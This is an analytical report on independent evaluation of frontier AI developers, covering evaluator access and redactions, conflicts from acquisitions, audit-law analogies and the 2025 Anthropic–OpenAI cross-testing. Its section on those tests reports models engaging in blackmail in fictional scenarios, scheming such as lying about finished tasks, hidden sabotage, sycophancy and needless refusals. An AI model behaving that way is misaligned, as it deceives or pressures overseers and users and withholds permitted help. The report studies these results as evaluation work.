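- Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.
- Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, which they can publicly challenge.
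- METR is alone in the highest tier, which adds employee-like access to similar publication rights.

METR can publicly say whether it considers a redaction justified, but it cannot reveal the hidden information. An unjustified redaction would therefore do Anthropic more harm than it would under the terms of the summer exercise at OpenAI. Under all these arrangements, a former evaluator may remember facts that would change how readers understand a published report but be unable to mention them.

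### What happens when the work ends

The contracts behind these arrangements are unpublished, and the announced terms leave out much of what would happen at the end.

After the summer monitoring exercise, OpenAI had little equipment or material to recover because the researchers' devices had stayed on its premises. METR's team will presumably have to return Anthropic's computers. Neither company has announced whether evaluators must delete their notes, drafts or correspondence.

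Apollo's and Transluce's access to OpenAI has a planned length, but METR's access to Anthropic has no public end date, so someone will eventually have to decide to end it. The public terms do not specify when a developer may close an evaluator's accounts early, or whether the evaluator would first get time to finish its work.

Evaluators usually keep some version of their findings. When a METR employee tested Anthropic's internal monitoring earlier in the year, METR gave Anthropic a 26-page report and shared a redacted version with only some METR staff (METR, 2026). It is not public whether METR and Redwood kept copies of their 61-page report to OpenAI.

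The evaluators' knowledge may become less useful as the developer changes its systems. METR and Redwood assessed OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it during the exercise. OpenAI later said it had fixed the problems affecting its production safeguards, though the evaluators had not verified the fixes. If the fixes work, an attacker would gain less from what the two researchers remember. Knowledge of how the company designs its monitoring could stay useful longer.

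The duty to keep this knowledge confidential may also expire. OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts set a two-year limit on that duty for information other than trade secrets, and OpenAI has not said whether the November agreements keep that limit.

Developers worry most about evaluators who go on to work with a rival. People familiar with the talks told Reuters that OpenAI and Anthropic feared embedded staff could take proprietary information to competitors. One of them said that, under measures being discussed, the developer's employees would observe embedded teams as they worked, and evaluators embedded at one laboratory could not work at another at the same time.

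Observers, or minders, could discourage an evaluator from copying files or asking about excluded subjects, but they could not influence how the evaluator used what they still knew after leaving. Observers could also learn what the evaluator was investigating, and their presence would conflict with METR's request for private interviews.

The effect of a ban on working at two laboratories would depend on whether it applied to individuals or to whole organisations. METR regularly works with competing laboratories. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave it access to their most capable internal models during the same weeks. If that work had counted as embedded evaluation, a ban on whole organisations would have prevented METR from comparing the developers. Such a ban would also force each of the few qualified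 groups to choose a single company.

METR's November agreement with OpenAI, signed a month after its team started at Anthropic, suggests that neither company has banned METR as a whole from working with both at once. Such a ban may still exist for individuals. METR could then assign different people to each company, but the ban would not stop someone from finishing at Anthropic and starting at OpenAI the following week. A waiting period could give sensitive information time to become outdated, though no public account of the terms mentions one.

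An evaluator could also leave METR for a job at a rival developer, and the public terms do not address this. California's rule against non-compete clauses would probably make a ban on such moves hard to enforce against an employee in California, so the developer whose models the evaluator had tested would have to rely on duties of confidentiality.

### How METR limits what its own staff know

METR tries to reduce the problem by limiting how many employees learn a secret. In February 2026, METR described a policy that sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to internally siloed. Information about unreleased models is at the most restricted end. Only the researchers directly involved know which developer a model comes from, what it can do and when METR is testing it.

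These researchers refer to the model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. They also usually avoid naming the developer. This makes it less likely that someone will accidentally reveal a developer's plans, or that a colleague who overhears them will learn much.

METR also separates the software for each project. The agents it uses for testing are public, and its core team can read the code that analyses the results. But for each evaluation, METR makes a secret copy of both that only the people working on that evaluation can open. Only they can send prompts to the model and see its answers. METR removes permissions when someone no longer needs them, and periodically reviews permissions to catch any it missed.

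Other rules cover what employees reveal to outsiders. New staff practise responding to sensitive questions in live mock interviews. Under the policy, staff should base comments about developers only on public information and avoid leaks that are easy to overlook, such as a revealing calendar entry on a meeting-room display or a bet on a prediction market. They should not even confirm that METR lacks access to something, because outsiders could then work out what it does have access to.

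The team at Anthropic is also separate from the rest of METR. According to Infobae, its members work under enforceable agreements, and other METR employees are excluded from the work, even those who collaborate with them on different projects. If one of the six later joined a competitor, Anthropic would have to worry about what that person knew, but much less about what everyone else at METR knew.

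These limits do not affect what the researchers on a project remember. If the whole Anthropic team left METR, the six people would take their knowledge to their next jobs, and METR would lose much of what it had learned there. Separation also makes it harder for colleagues to check a team's judgement against the evidence.

This description of the safeguards is METR's own, although it says they contributed to its certification under SOC 2 Type I, a standard for auditing the design of an organisation's security controls. METR also disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models, and later systematically probed METR's publicly accessible infrastructure. METR believes they reached no sensitive information in either case.

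### The power to end access as leverage over findings

An evaluator that wants to be invited back may soften its criticism even if the developer requests no changes to its report. Readers would find this hard to detect because self-censorship leaves no redactions to dispute.

METR is less exposed to financial pressure than a paid auditor. It took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face inquiry, although it used about $400,000 worth of free computing. It also raised funding commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But it still depends on AI companies for access to unreleased models. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* quotes a METR disclosure that work involving such access, together with subsidised use of companies' products, gives it an incentive to keep a "cordial relationship with AI companies".

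Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that a similar concern influenced their judgement calls while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions to their report on the attack. They write that METR depends on strong working relationships with companies, and that they knew the investigation might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback.

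They stand by their substantive claims and conclusions. Their admission still matters because emphasis and tone affect how seriously readers take a finding. The admission does not show that OpenAI threatened to end their access, or that they were protecting only METR's position. They were also trying to preserve outside investigations in general, and an evaluator with that aim can feel pressure to be lenient even if it expects no benefit for itself.

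Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy who now runs the company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that without standards, laboratories could control the access evaluators depend on, which would give the laboratories leverage over what evaluators report. She believes evaluators know, explicitly or implicitly, that their privileged access "comes at a cost".

Developers can also use this bargaining power to set terms before the work starts. NPR reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test the Astra model before its release but gave it four. An independent evaluation often needs at least 20, according to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators that SecureBio cites in its disclosure. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, says companies can almost dictate terms, and evaluators can only decide which terms to accept.

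In September evaluators published an open letter setting out minimum conditions for their work. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI systems. The letter calls for independent control of findings, broad access to AI laboratories and protection from retaliation. Protection from retaliation is the most relevant to revocation, because a right to publish is less useful if an evaluator expects to lose access for publishing.

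Developers reply that they need some control to protect trade secrets. An embedded evaluator may see information that would save a competitor months of work, and technology companies routinely forbid partners to share such information without consent. Contract language that Reuters saw likewise bars evaluators from publishing a developer's confidential information without the developer's consent.

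Anthropic says returning evaluators control their methods, criteria and conclusions and decide what to publish. It reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models operate and the two sides establish a working relationship. OpenAI says it does not seek to approve the full text of reports but wants to protect sensitive information.

Developers have a legitimate concern about trade secrets, but that alone doesn't determine which facts they should be able to hide. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information evaluators need overlaps with the laboratories' intellectual property, which can lead to arguments and redactions. Agreeing in advance on narrow categories of information that can be withheld leaves a developer less room to label an embarrassing fact a trade secret.

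Evaluators have some power in these negotiations. Two people familiar with the talks said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic disputes that this describes all its discussions. On 15 October, it announced that it could not veto METR's findings. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly promised evaluators editorial freedom in September, which would have made a veto hard to defend.

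METR's record with Anthropic also suggests that evaluators do not always lose access when they criticise a developer. In May METR (2026) published an unfavourable review of part of Anthropic's February risk report, and five months later Anthropic gave METR wider access than any other evaluator. METR has since published two more reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. But outsiders can see only the criticism evaluators chose to publish, and Anthropic may have had more to gain from admitting a known critic than from excluding one.

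SecureBio is in a weaker position because Anthropic has said it will consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights after the current review. This gives SecureBio a reason to please the company it is assessing, even if Anthropic intends to judge only the quality of the work. Published criteria for moving evaluators between tiers would make it easier to tell whether a promotion or demotion depended on the findings.

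Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The daily work is similar, but a bank cannot send an examiner away for reaching conclusions it dislikes, because the law guarantees the examiner's access. METR has access only through an agreement with Anthropic. The White House Accord, which the leading developers signed in September, commits them to independent evaluation without specifying how it should work. Kokotajlo argues that only a legal requirement for outside evaluations, including rules on how extensive they must be, would change the balance of power.

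## Evaluators that are bought: Scale AI, Faculty and Hugging Face

An evaluator can end up working for a different company without changing jobs if someone buys the firm. If the buyer competes with a developer whose models the firm has tested, the developer has to worry about leaks. If the buyer sells to that developer or owns shares in it, the firm may become too lenient, which should worry the public more than the developer.

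Since 2025, three firms that test AI models, or may soon test them inside a developer, have made such a deal, and a fourth has reportedly turned one down.

| Firm | Role as evaluator | Buyer or investor | Stage of the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | First independent evaluator for the US AI Safety Institute, February 2025 | Meta | Investment for a 49% stake, June 2025 |
| Faculty | Embedded evaluator at Anthropic, announced 18 September 2026 | Accenture | Agreed 6 January 2026, completed 16 March 2026 |
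| Hugging Face | In talks with Anthropic, October 2026 | Nvidia | Confirmed 3 September 2026, with completion expected in the first half of 2027 |
| Goodfire | Assessor at OpenAI, November 2026 | OpenAI | Considered by OpenAI; Goodfire reportedly declined |

### Scale AI and Meta's competitors

Scale AI mainly supplies training data. Its annotators, who include historians and scientists with advanced degrees, label examples for developers for up to $100 each, according to Verdict. Its research arm also tests models and agreed to develop new tests with the US AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI. As Scale AI described the agreement, developers of any size could have Scale test their models and then choose whether to share the results with the institute and its counterparts abroad. The government would not need to build its own testing infrastructure.

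Four months later Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale. The shares it bought carried no votes, according to *How Meta's $14.3B Scale AI investment triggers shake-up* (Nguyen, 2025), but Meta also hired Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run its new "superintelligence" unit. Wang kept his seat on Scale's board. Members of his team moved to Meta with him, according to *Meta Befriends Scale AI*. Summer Yue, the director of research whom Scale quoted when it announced the government agreement, later led alignment work at Meta.

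Meta's competitors had already given Scale a lot of information. Customers often shared proprietary data and prototype products, according to Net Influencer, which relays reporting by Reuters. Even from an order for labels, such as a sudden request for thousands of worked chemistry problems, a supplier can guess what a developer's next model is supposed to be good at.

Scale held this information as a data supplier, and its announcement named no developer that had signed up for the government-backed tests. But any competitor of Meta that volunteered for them after June 2025 would have given a model, possibly unreleased, to a company that Meta owned almost half of.

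Clients reacted within days. By 16 June Google, Scale's largest customer, was reportedly cutting ties, and Microsoft and xAI were reconsidering theirs, according to *Meta's $14.3 Billion Stake in Scale AI Sparks Client Exodus* (Chawla, 2025). OpenAI had reduced its use of Scale months earlier, and its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, at first indicated that it would keep Scale as one of many suppliers. By 19 June OpenAI was ending the work, according to Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025). The reports about Google rely on unnamed sources, and Google declined to comment.

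By leaving, these clients stopped the flow of new material, but some of Scale's staff now worked for Meta.

Scale said publicly that it was still independent and would protect its customers' data. Its customers had few ways to check this, and Wang's two roles made it harder to believe. He ran Meta's most ambitious AI project while serving as a Scale director. Directors can normally see a company's records, so he had a claim to information about a supplier to Google and OpenAI. Meta's lack of votes limited its control over Scale but did little to limit what it could learn.

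Scale's tests were sensitive too. Its lab had co-created Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, and the makers keep some of the questions unpublished. A developer that obtained those questions could train a model on them and raise its score without making it more capable.

It is unclear what became of the government agreement. Scale's announcement includes no end date or condition about ownership. Verdict reported in June 2025 that the US government was likely to remain a Scale client, but this concerned the data business. The institute had less reason than Google to fear that Meta would learn its plans, but it had reason to ask whether Google would still volunteer a model for testing. Voluntary testing can fail if developers decline to take part, even if nobody cancels it.

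### Faculty, Hugging Face and their owners' business ties

Faculty is a British AI company that had about 400 staff when the consulting group Accenture agreed to buy it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Accenture Agrees to Buy UK's Palantir Rival Faculty In AI Push* (2026). The Stack (2026) lists the National Health Service, the UK Ministry of Defence and OpenAI among Faculty's customers at the time. Accenture completed the purchase in March, and six months later Anthropic announced that Faculty would lead a team of embedded evaluators to test models and safeguards and assess alignment. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it is still working out many of the details.

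Anthropic therefore knew who owned Faculty when it chose the firm. OpenAI became a Faculty customer before the sale, and Faculty now belongs to Accenture, which will have employee-like access to OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* reports that Accenture also plans to evaluate other developers. That could eventually give it inside knowledge of several rivals.

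In this case leniency is the greater risk. Anthropic will pay for the work directly, although it believes funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. In December 2025 they also set up a joint group to help companies adopt Anthropic's model Claude, and Accenture planned to train about 30,000 staff to use it. If Accenture's evaluators reported a serious problem with Claude, they would damage the reputation of a product their colleagues recommend to clients.

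In an open letter published on the day of the Faculty announcement, researchers asked that evaluators have no "other significant commercial business" with frontier AI companies. Accenture appears to fail this test. Anthropic presents Accenture's work with businesses as an advantage, because evaluators learn from it how companies use AI in practice. Accenture is also so large that Anthropic's fees will make up a small part of its revenue, which protects it from a kind of pressure a small evaluator would feel.

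Hugging Face, which hosts more than three million AI models, is at an earlier stage with both its buyer and Anthropic. Nvidia confirmed on 3 September that it would pay $12.93 billion for the company. Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026) gives the first half of 2027 as the expected completion date. Regulators still had to approve the deal, according to *'The planets aligned'* (Hale, 2026). Reuters reported on 15 October that Anthropic was talking to Hugging Face about becoming an evaluator. If they sign an agreement before the purchase is complete, Anthropic will be giving access to a firm that is still independent but has an agreed buyer.

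Ownership by Nvidia would raise both concerns. Nvidia sells chips to AI developers, and in November 2025 it agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, so a damaging report could cost it money. It also releases its own models, and its chips compete with those of Google and Amazon, which Anthropic also uses. An evaluator inside Anthropic might see how well training works on the competing chips, which Nvidia would find useful when negotiating its next sale.

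Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has promised that Hugging Face will keep supporting models from every developer and will not require customers to use Nvidia's hardware, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026). These promises cover what customers can run on the platform, but they don't address what an evaluator employed by Hugging Face could tell Nvidia.

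Even a purchase that never happens can create a conflict of interest, as Goodfire's case shows. thezvi relays a report by *The Information* that OpenAI considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable in another way. OpenAI later engaged Goodfire as an assessor, with what Goodfire calls "deep access" to internal models and systems, a phrase that Mother Jones criticises as vague. A purchase would have turned an outside assessor into an internal team. Goodfire is still independent, but its owners know that the company it is assessing might pay billions for it. A harsh report could make another offer less likely, and a public list of shareholders would not reveal this incentive.

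### Why a sale is harder to handle than a departure

When an individual evaluator leaves for a new job, their old employer keeps the files and the contract with the developer, and can close the person's accounts and give the work to a colleague. When the whole company is sold, the new owner gains on the same day the staff who remember the developer's secrets, the records that contain them and the contract that governs them, without anyone having to copy a file or break a promise.

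An acquisition may leave a company's legal position unchanged. When a buyer acquires the company's shares, the company remains the same legal entity, its accounts at the developer still work, and its confidentiality agreement still applies. Many contracts forbid a party to transfer the agreement to someone else, but a share sale usually involves no such transfer. The buyer can still appoint new managers, move staff to other projects and decide which clients to keep.

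Clients also tend to learn of an acquisition late. Hugging Face approached Nvidia during the summer and the two quickly reached an agreement, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face for $12.9 billion*. The first press report came about a week before the announcement. An evaluator could similarly spend weeks working inside a developer while secretly negotiating with that developer's competitor or supplier. Its incentives would change once talks began, long before its ownership formally changed.

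The structure of a deal affects how much warning clients get. A large purchase usually has to wait for competition authorities, which in Hugging Face's case gives its partners months to prepare. US merger-notification rules cover voting shares, so a company can buy a non-voting stake like Meta's without that wait.

A developer that shuts out a newly acquired firm also loses the whole evaluation team at once, not just one member of it.

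### Change-of-control clauses and notice

A change-of-control clause lets one party end or renegotiate a contract if the other gets a new owner. OpenAI used one in 2026 against Cursor, a coding tool. Cursor was a customer of OpenAI and did not evaluate it, but the sequence shows how such a clause works:

1. In June SpaceX, which owns OpenAI's competitor xAI, announced a $60 billion deal for Cursor's developer, as Shah and Kalia report. The deal closed on 14 August, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition*.
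2. The closing gave OpenAI a limited period in which it could cancel. It notified SpaceX on 28 August.
3. OpenAI proposed to end access on 12 November, giving the longest notice the contract allowed. In the meantime it would supply no new models, including Astra.

OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it could not be confident SpaceX would follow its terms, because Elon Musk's companies had violated contracts before. It chose a long notice period for the sake of developers who relied on its models through Cursor.

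The proposed cut-off came ninety days after the sale closed. That delay is reasonable for models that anyone can buy, but far too long for an evaluator with access to an unreleased model that lacks safeguards. A developer would want to suspend that access as soon as it heard of the sale. It could still let the evaluator finish its report from the results already collected, so that the suspension did not suppress the findings.

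The definition of control matters just as much, because contracts often define it as a majority of the votes, and Meta's stake in Scale carried none. A clause written for evaluators would need to cover both significant investment by a competitor and the departure of named senior staff to that competitor. Otherwise a buyer could acquire most of what matters about a firm without triggering the clause.

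An evaluator could give notice when it signs a deal instead of when the deal closes. In Cursor's case, this would have given OpenAI about two more months. Notice of negotiations would be more useful, but a buyer will rarely agree to it because a leak could raise the price. An evaluator could instead stop accepting new confidential material while it negotiates, though the pause might reveal the talks.

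These clauses give the developer another pretext for removing a critic. They also do little for oversight when the evaluator's new owner is friendly to the developer, because the developer then has no reason to invoke them. Anthropic might cancel an agreement if a competitor bought its evaluator, but it would gain nothing by cancelling if the buyer were an investor in Anthropic. Contracts between a developer and its evaluator can therefore address leaks fairly well, but rules against leniency have to come from a third party.

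### Returning records and separating staff

A contract can require an evaluator to return or destroy confidential records before a new owner takes over. This limits what the buyer receives, but it can also destroy the evidence behind published findings. If someone later questioned a report, the evaluator might be unable to defend it.

Financial auditing deals with this by requiring auditors of listed US companies to keep their working papers for seven years. Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), enacted in 2026, instead requires the AI developer to keep each unredacted audit report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five more years, according to DLA Piper (2026). An auditor about to be sold could then delete its copy without the report being lost. But the only full copy might then belong to the developer that the auditor criticised, and the act gives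 no state agency an explicit right to see it. A neutral custodian could hold the evidence instead, at some extra cost.

Information barriers let an evaluator keep its records after a sale while limiting who can see them. Companies considering a merger already use "clean teams", as Brundage and colleagues describe. Their members may see the other side's confidential information but take no part in decisions where it would create a conflict. A company that buys an evaluator could likewise keep the evaluation team's files and managers separate from the rest of the business.

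A barrier is weak if the same person has authority on both sides of it. Wang was a director of Scale while leading Meta's AI unit. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, also became Accenture's chief technology officer and joined its group-wide management committee, according to Accenture (2026). Neither arrangement proves that anyone passed on confidential information, but a developer would reasonably want an outsider to confirm that people like Wang and Warner have no access to evaluation records.

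METR's system of separating projects would help here, because most of the staff a buyer acquired would know little about any particular developer. But a new owner could abolish that system unless the contracts with developers required it to continue.

### What financial auditing requires

The rules for financial auditors are mostly meant to prevent leniency. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it, and ignored signs of fraud. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect and discipline the auditors of listed companies.

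The act also introduced a one-year cooling-off rule. An accounting firm may not audit a listed company if the company's chief executive, controller, chief financial officer or chief accounting officer worked on the company's audit as an employee of that firm during the previous year. The restriction applies to the firm, so the individual can still change jobs. A similar rule for AI evaluators would avoid conflict with California law, which voids most non-compete clauses. If a developer hired METR's lead evaluator, for example, METR would have to wait a year before assessing that developer again.

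Such a rule would not prevent leaks, because it does not apply when an auditor joins the client's competitor. It also fits a sale poorly, because it is designed for one person moving from the audit firm to the client, whereas a buyer acquires the whole team and nobody changes jobs.

Other rules address ownership and business ties more directly. The Securities and Exchange Commission bars auditors from direct business relationships with their clients, except for providing professional services and buying the client's products as ordinary customers. This rule would probably bar Accenture from auditing Anthropic while the two run a joint business. The PCAOB requires auditors to tell the client's audit committee in writing, at least once a year, about any relationship that could reasonably affect their independence.

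State licensing laws generally require certified public accountants to own a majority of an accounting firm, so an ordinary company cannot buy its auditor outright. Private-equity investors get around this by buying a firm's consulting business and leaving the audit practice in a separate company that accountants own. A buyer could divide an AI evaluator in the same way, but no comparable licensing system would require it to.

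### What AI proposals and state laws require

Brundage and colleagues want to adapt much of this system to AI. They propose public registers of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between auditors and developers. They would also bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit. If a long cooling-off period would exclude too many of the few available experts, they would let recent employees of AI companies work as subcontractors on narrow technical questions.

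They also warn against depending on one client for too much revenue. They doubt that AI auditors could stay below the limit often set in other fields, 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, because there are so few frontier developers to audit.

Brundage and colleagues report that AEF-1, the voluntary standard for evaluators, requires them to disclose potential conflicts, including financial dependence. Disclosure would help if evaluators had to update it after a sale. A declaration Scale made in February 2025 would have been badly out of date by the end of June.

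Illinois was the first state to require independent audits. Starting on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify if that is later, large frontier developers must hire an auditor every year, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). A developer may not retain an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state-level effort to regulate frontier AI*. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment may not depend on the results.

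This would stop Meta from hiring Scale to audit it. It might not stop Google from hiring Scale, because the conflict there is that Meta, which owns part of Scale, competes with Google. The act also requires screening for conflicts of interest, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and this might cover Google's case. Whether Hugging Face could audit Anthropic could depend on whether Nvidia's shares in Anthropic counted as Hugging Face's own.

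Leaks would be a serious danger under the Illinois act because auditors will see so much. According to Wilson Sonsini, the developer must give them everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of material it publishes. Auditors must follow the developer's security and confidentiality requirements. A developer could presumably use those requirements to make an auditor report a planned sale of its business and keep its staff separate from the buyer's.

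California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would require AI auditors to register with a state agency and let people report auditors' misconduct. A register could show clients who owns an auditor if auditors had to update their entries promptly.

| Rule or proposal | If the developer being audited buys the evaluator | If that developer's competitor buys the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | The evaluator is no longer an independent third party | An access agreement could list a sale as grounds for revoking access |
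| AEF-1 | The evaluator must disclose the conflict | Disclosure helps if it covers competitors and stays up to date |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer may not retain the evaluator | No clear ban; confidentiality rules and conflict screening may help |
| California AB 1405, as introduced | Registration could make the link visible | Registration could make the link visible |

The Illinois rule forbids a developer to retain an auditor with a financial interest, but it leaves open what should happen if a sale creates that interest halfway through an audit. Stopping the audit would protect its independence but delay the findings, perhaps by months. If it continued, outsiders would have reason to distrust the report.

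Someone other than the developer would need to make that decision, since the developer might choose whichever outcome suited it. Brundage and colleagues propose a body modelled on the PCAOB that could hold auditors accountable and revoke their accreditation. If auditors also had to tell this body when they were sold, it could review the new owner and decide whether the audit should continue, even if the developer had no objection.

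## Competitors that test each other: Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025

A developer's competitor can buy an evaluator. Anthropic and OpenAI were already competitors when they ran their own safety tests on each other's models in the summer of 2025. Weeks after finishing its tests, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude. It publicly complained about what OpenAI's staff had done while preparing their next model, GPT-5, and did not mention the joint tests in that complaint.

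### How the two companies ran the tests

Each company gave the other access through its API, the interface that customers' software uses to query a model, and relaxed some of the filters that normally screen such queries. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) dates Anthropic's tests to June and early July. Both companies' reports describe models that were already public, although Fortune (2026) later wrote that the companies had tested models before release.

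Each company therefore had only slightly more access than a paying customer, and neither received unreleased models or model internals. OpenAI could read Claude's written reasoning and quoted it at length, but Anthropic had to leave out any test that depended on the private reasoning of OpenAI's models.

Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. For most of the work, it had a version of Claude trained only to be helpful pose as users in invented situations. Another Claude model scored the conversations. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with clearly harmful requests, such as instructions for improvised bombs, when the simulated operator's instructions encouraged it. On most tests, o3 did as well as or better than Anthropic's best public models. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, meaning it flattered users or agreed with them too readily.

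OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and reported that both were good at obeying an operator's instructions when a user tried to override them, slightly better than o3. The Claude models did less well than o3 and o4-mini against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

| Tester | What the test measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Needless refusals in extreme scenarios | High scores in about 4% of transcripts for o3, under 1% for Sonnet 4 |
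| Anthropic | Blackmail in fictional scenarios, modified for reasoning models | o3 in 9% of samples, o4-mini in 1% |
| OpenAI | Keeping a password secret | Perfect scores for Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 |
| OpenAI | Factual questions without web access | Claude models refused up to 70%; o3 and o4-mini refused less and made more false statements |
| OpenAI | Scheming, such as lying about a finished task, in 13 environments run 100 times each | Lowest rates overall for o3 and Sonnet 4; almost no difference between the companies |

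Neither company treats these results as a precise ranking. Anthropic had built its software for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use errors in about 6% of transcripts. Claude models succeeded far more often than OpenAI's in a test of hidden sabotage, but Anthropic attributed most of the gap to its software, which discarded the OpenAI models' reasoning between turns. OpenAI checked its jailbreak results by hand and concluded that, in one test, errors by the automatic grader explained most of Claude's apparent disadvantage against o3 and o4-mini.

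A competitor has a motive to make a rival's model look bad, but both companies published results that favoured the other, which is some evidence that they reported fairly. But they had exchanged results before publication, and each knew that the other was about to publish results on its rival's models, so both had a reason to be polite.

### Why Anthropic cut off OpenAI

The public learned on 1 August that Anthropic had revoked OpenAI's API access. Anthropic's spokesman, Christopher Nulty, told *WIRED* magazine that OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, ahead of GPT-5's release, and called this a direct violation of the terms of service. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) quotes those terms, which forbid customers to use Claude to build a competing product or train a competing model "except as expressly approved by Anthropic".

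According to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and systematically compared it with its own models. The comparisons covered coding, creative writing, and responses to prompts about self-harm, defamation and child sexual abuse material. OpenAI's chief communications officer, Hannah Wong, replied that evaluating other companies' systems to measure progress and improve safety was standard in the industry. She called Anthropic's decision to block access disappointing and noted that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API.

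OpenAI released GPT-5 in early August, and the two companies published their findings on 27 August. The cut-off therefore came too late to interrupt Anthropic's tests and did not prevent publication. iAfrica reports that both teams wanted to continue this kind of work and that Nicholas Carlini, a safety researcher at Anthropic, hoped it would become a regular practice.

Anthropic said it would make an exception. Cybernews' *Anthropic pulls the plug on OpenAI's access to Claude models* quotes Nulty as saying that OpenAI would have API access for "benchmarking and safety evaluations". But The Decoder reports that Anthropic did not say whether OpenAI would still qualify. Neither company has published the exception's terms, so outsiders cannot tell how much testing it allowed.

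OpenAI had been Anthropic's competitor throughout, so its status had not changed in the way an evaluator's does when a rival buys it. Anthropic had instead changed its view of how OpenAI was using the access, at a time when GPT-5 threatened Claude's lead in programming. Two months earlier, Anthropic had acted on a prospective change in status when it withdrew most of the coding company Windsurf's access to Claude after reports that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". OpenAI never completed the purchase. Windsurf's leaders went to Google, and another company, Cognition, took over the rest of the company.

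### Dividing access by purpose

The exception requires Anthropic to distinguish safety testing from product development. Anthropic can see the query and Claude's answer, but the purpose depends on what OpenAI does with the answer afterwards. Suppose someone at OpenAI sends Claude a prompt about self-harm. Anthropic's records would look the same whether a safety researcher used the reply to judge how responsibly Claude behaves or a product team adjusted GPT-5 to match it.

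The two purposes also overlap inside OpenAI, because making a model safer usually makes it a better product. In one of the joint tests, OpenAI told models to act as a maths tutor and guide students without revealing the answer, then tried to talk them out of following those instructions. Both a developer and a school choosing a tutor want to know whether a model can keep to its instructions under pressure. OpenAI also wrote that it was valuable to study how both companies approach false statements, a problem it was working on for its own models.

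This makes it hard to judge OpenAI's defence from the public statements. OpenAI described its use as benchmarking and safety work, which Anthropic said it would continue to allow. If OpenAI's engineers also used Claude Code to help write GPT-5's software, that would be a different activity and much easier to prohibit. Nulty's statement suggests they did something like this, but he did not publicly describe how they had used the tool.

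Anthropic could look at the number of queries instead. Large-scale copying produces many queries, often repetitive and aimed at particular abilities, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying*. Safety testing can look similar. Running each of OpenAI's 13 scheming environments 100 times takes 1,300 runs for a single model. Participants in Anthropic's Fellows programme and researchers at Thinking Machines Lab generated more than 300,000 scenarios to compare models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. In its complaint about copying, Anthropic attributes fewer exchanges, about 150,000, to the Chinese developer DeepSeek. A query limit strict enough to stop DeepSeek could also stop legitimate research.

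Dividing access by account, staff and tool is more practical. OpenAI's safety team could have its own account, without Claude Code, and use it only for tests that both companies had approved. The team would promise to keep the answers from OpenAI's product teams. Anthropic could then close OpenAI's other accounts and leave the safety account open. It would still have to trust OpenAI to keep the promise, since it could not see who read the results. An approved list would also give OpenAI less freedom to follow up surprising answers, and testers often find serious problems by doing so.

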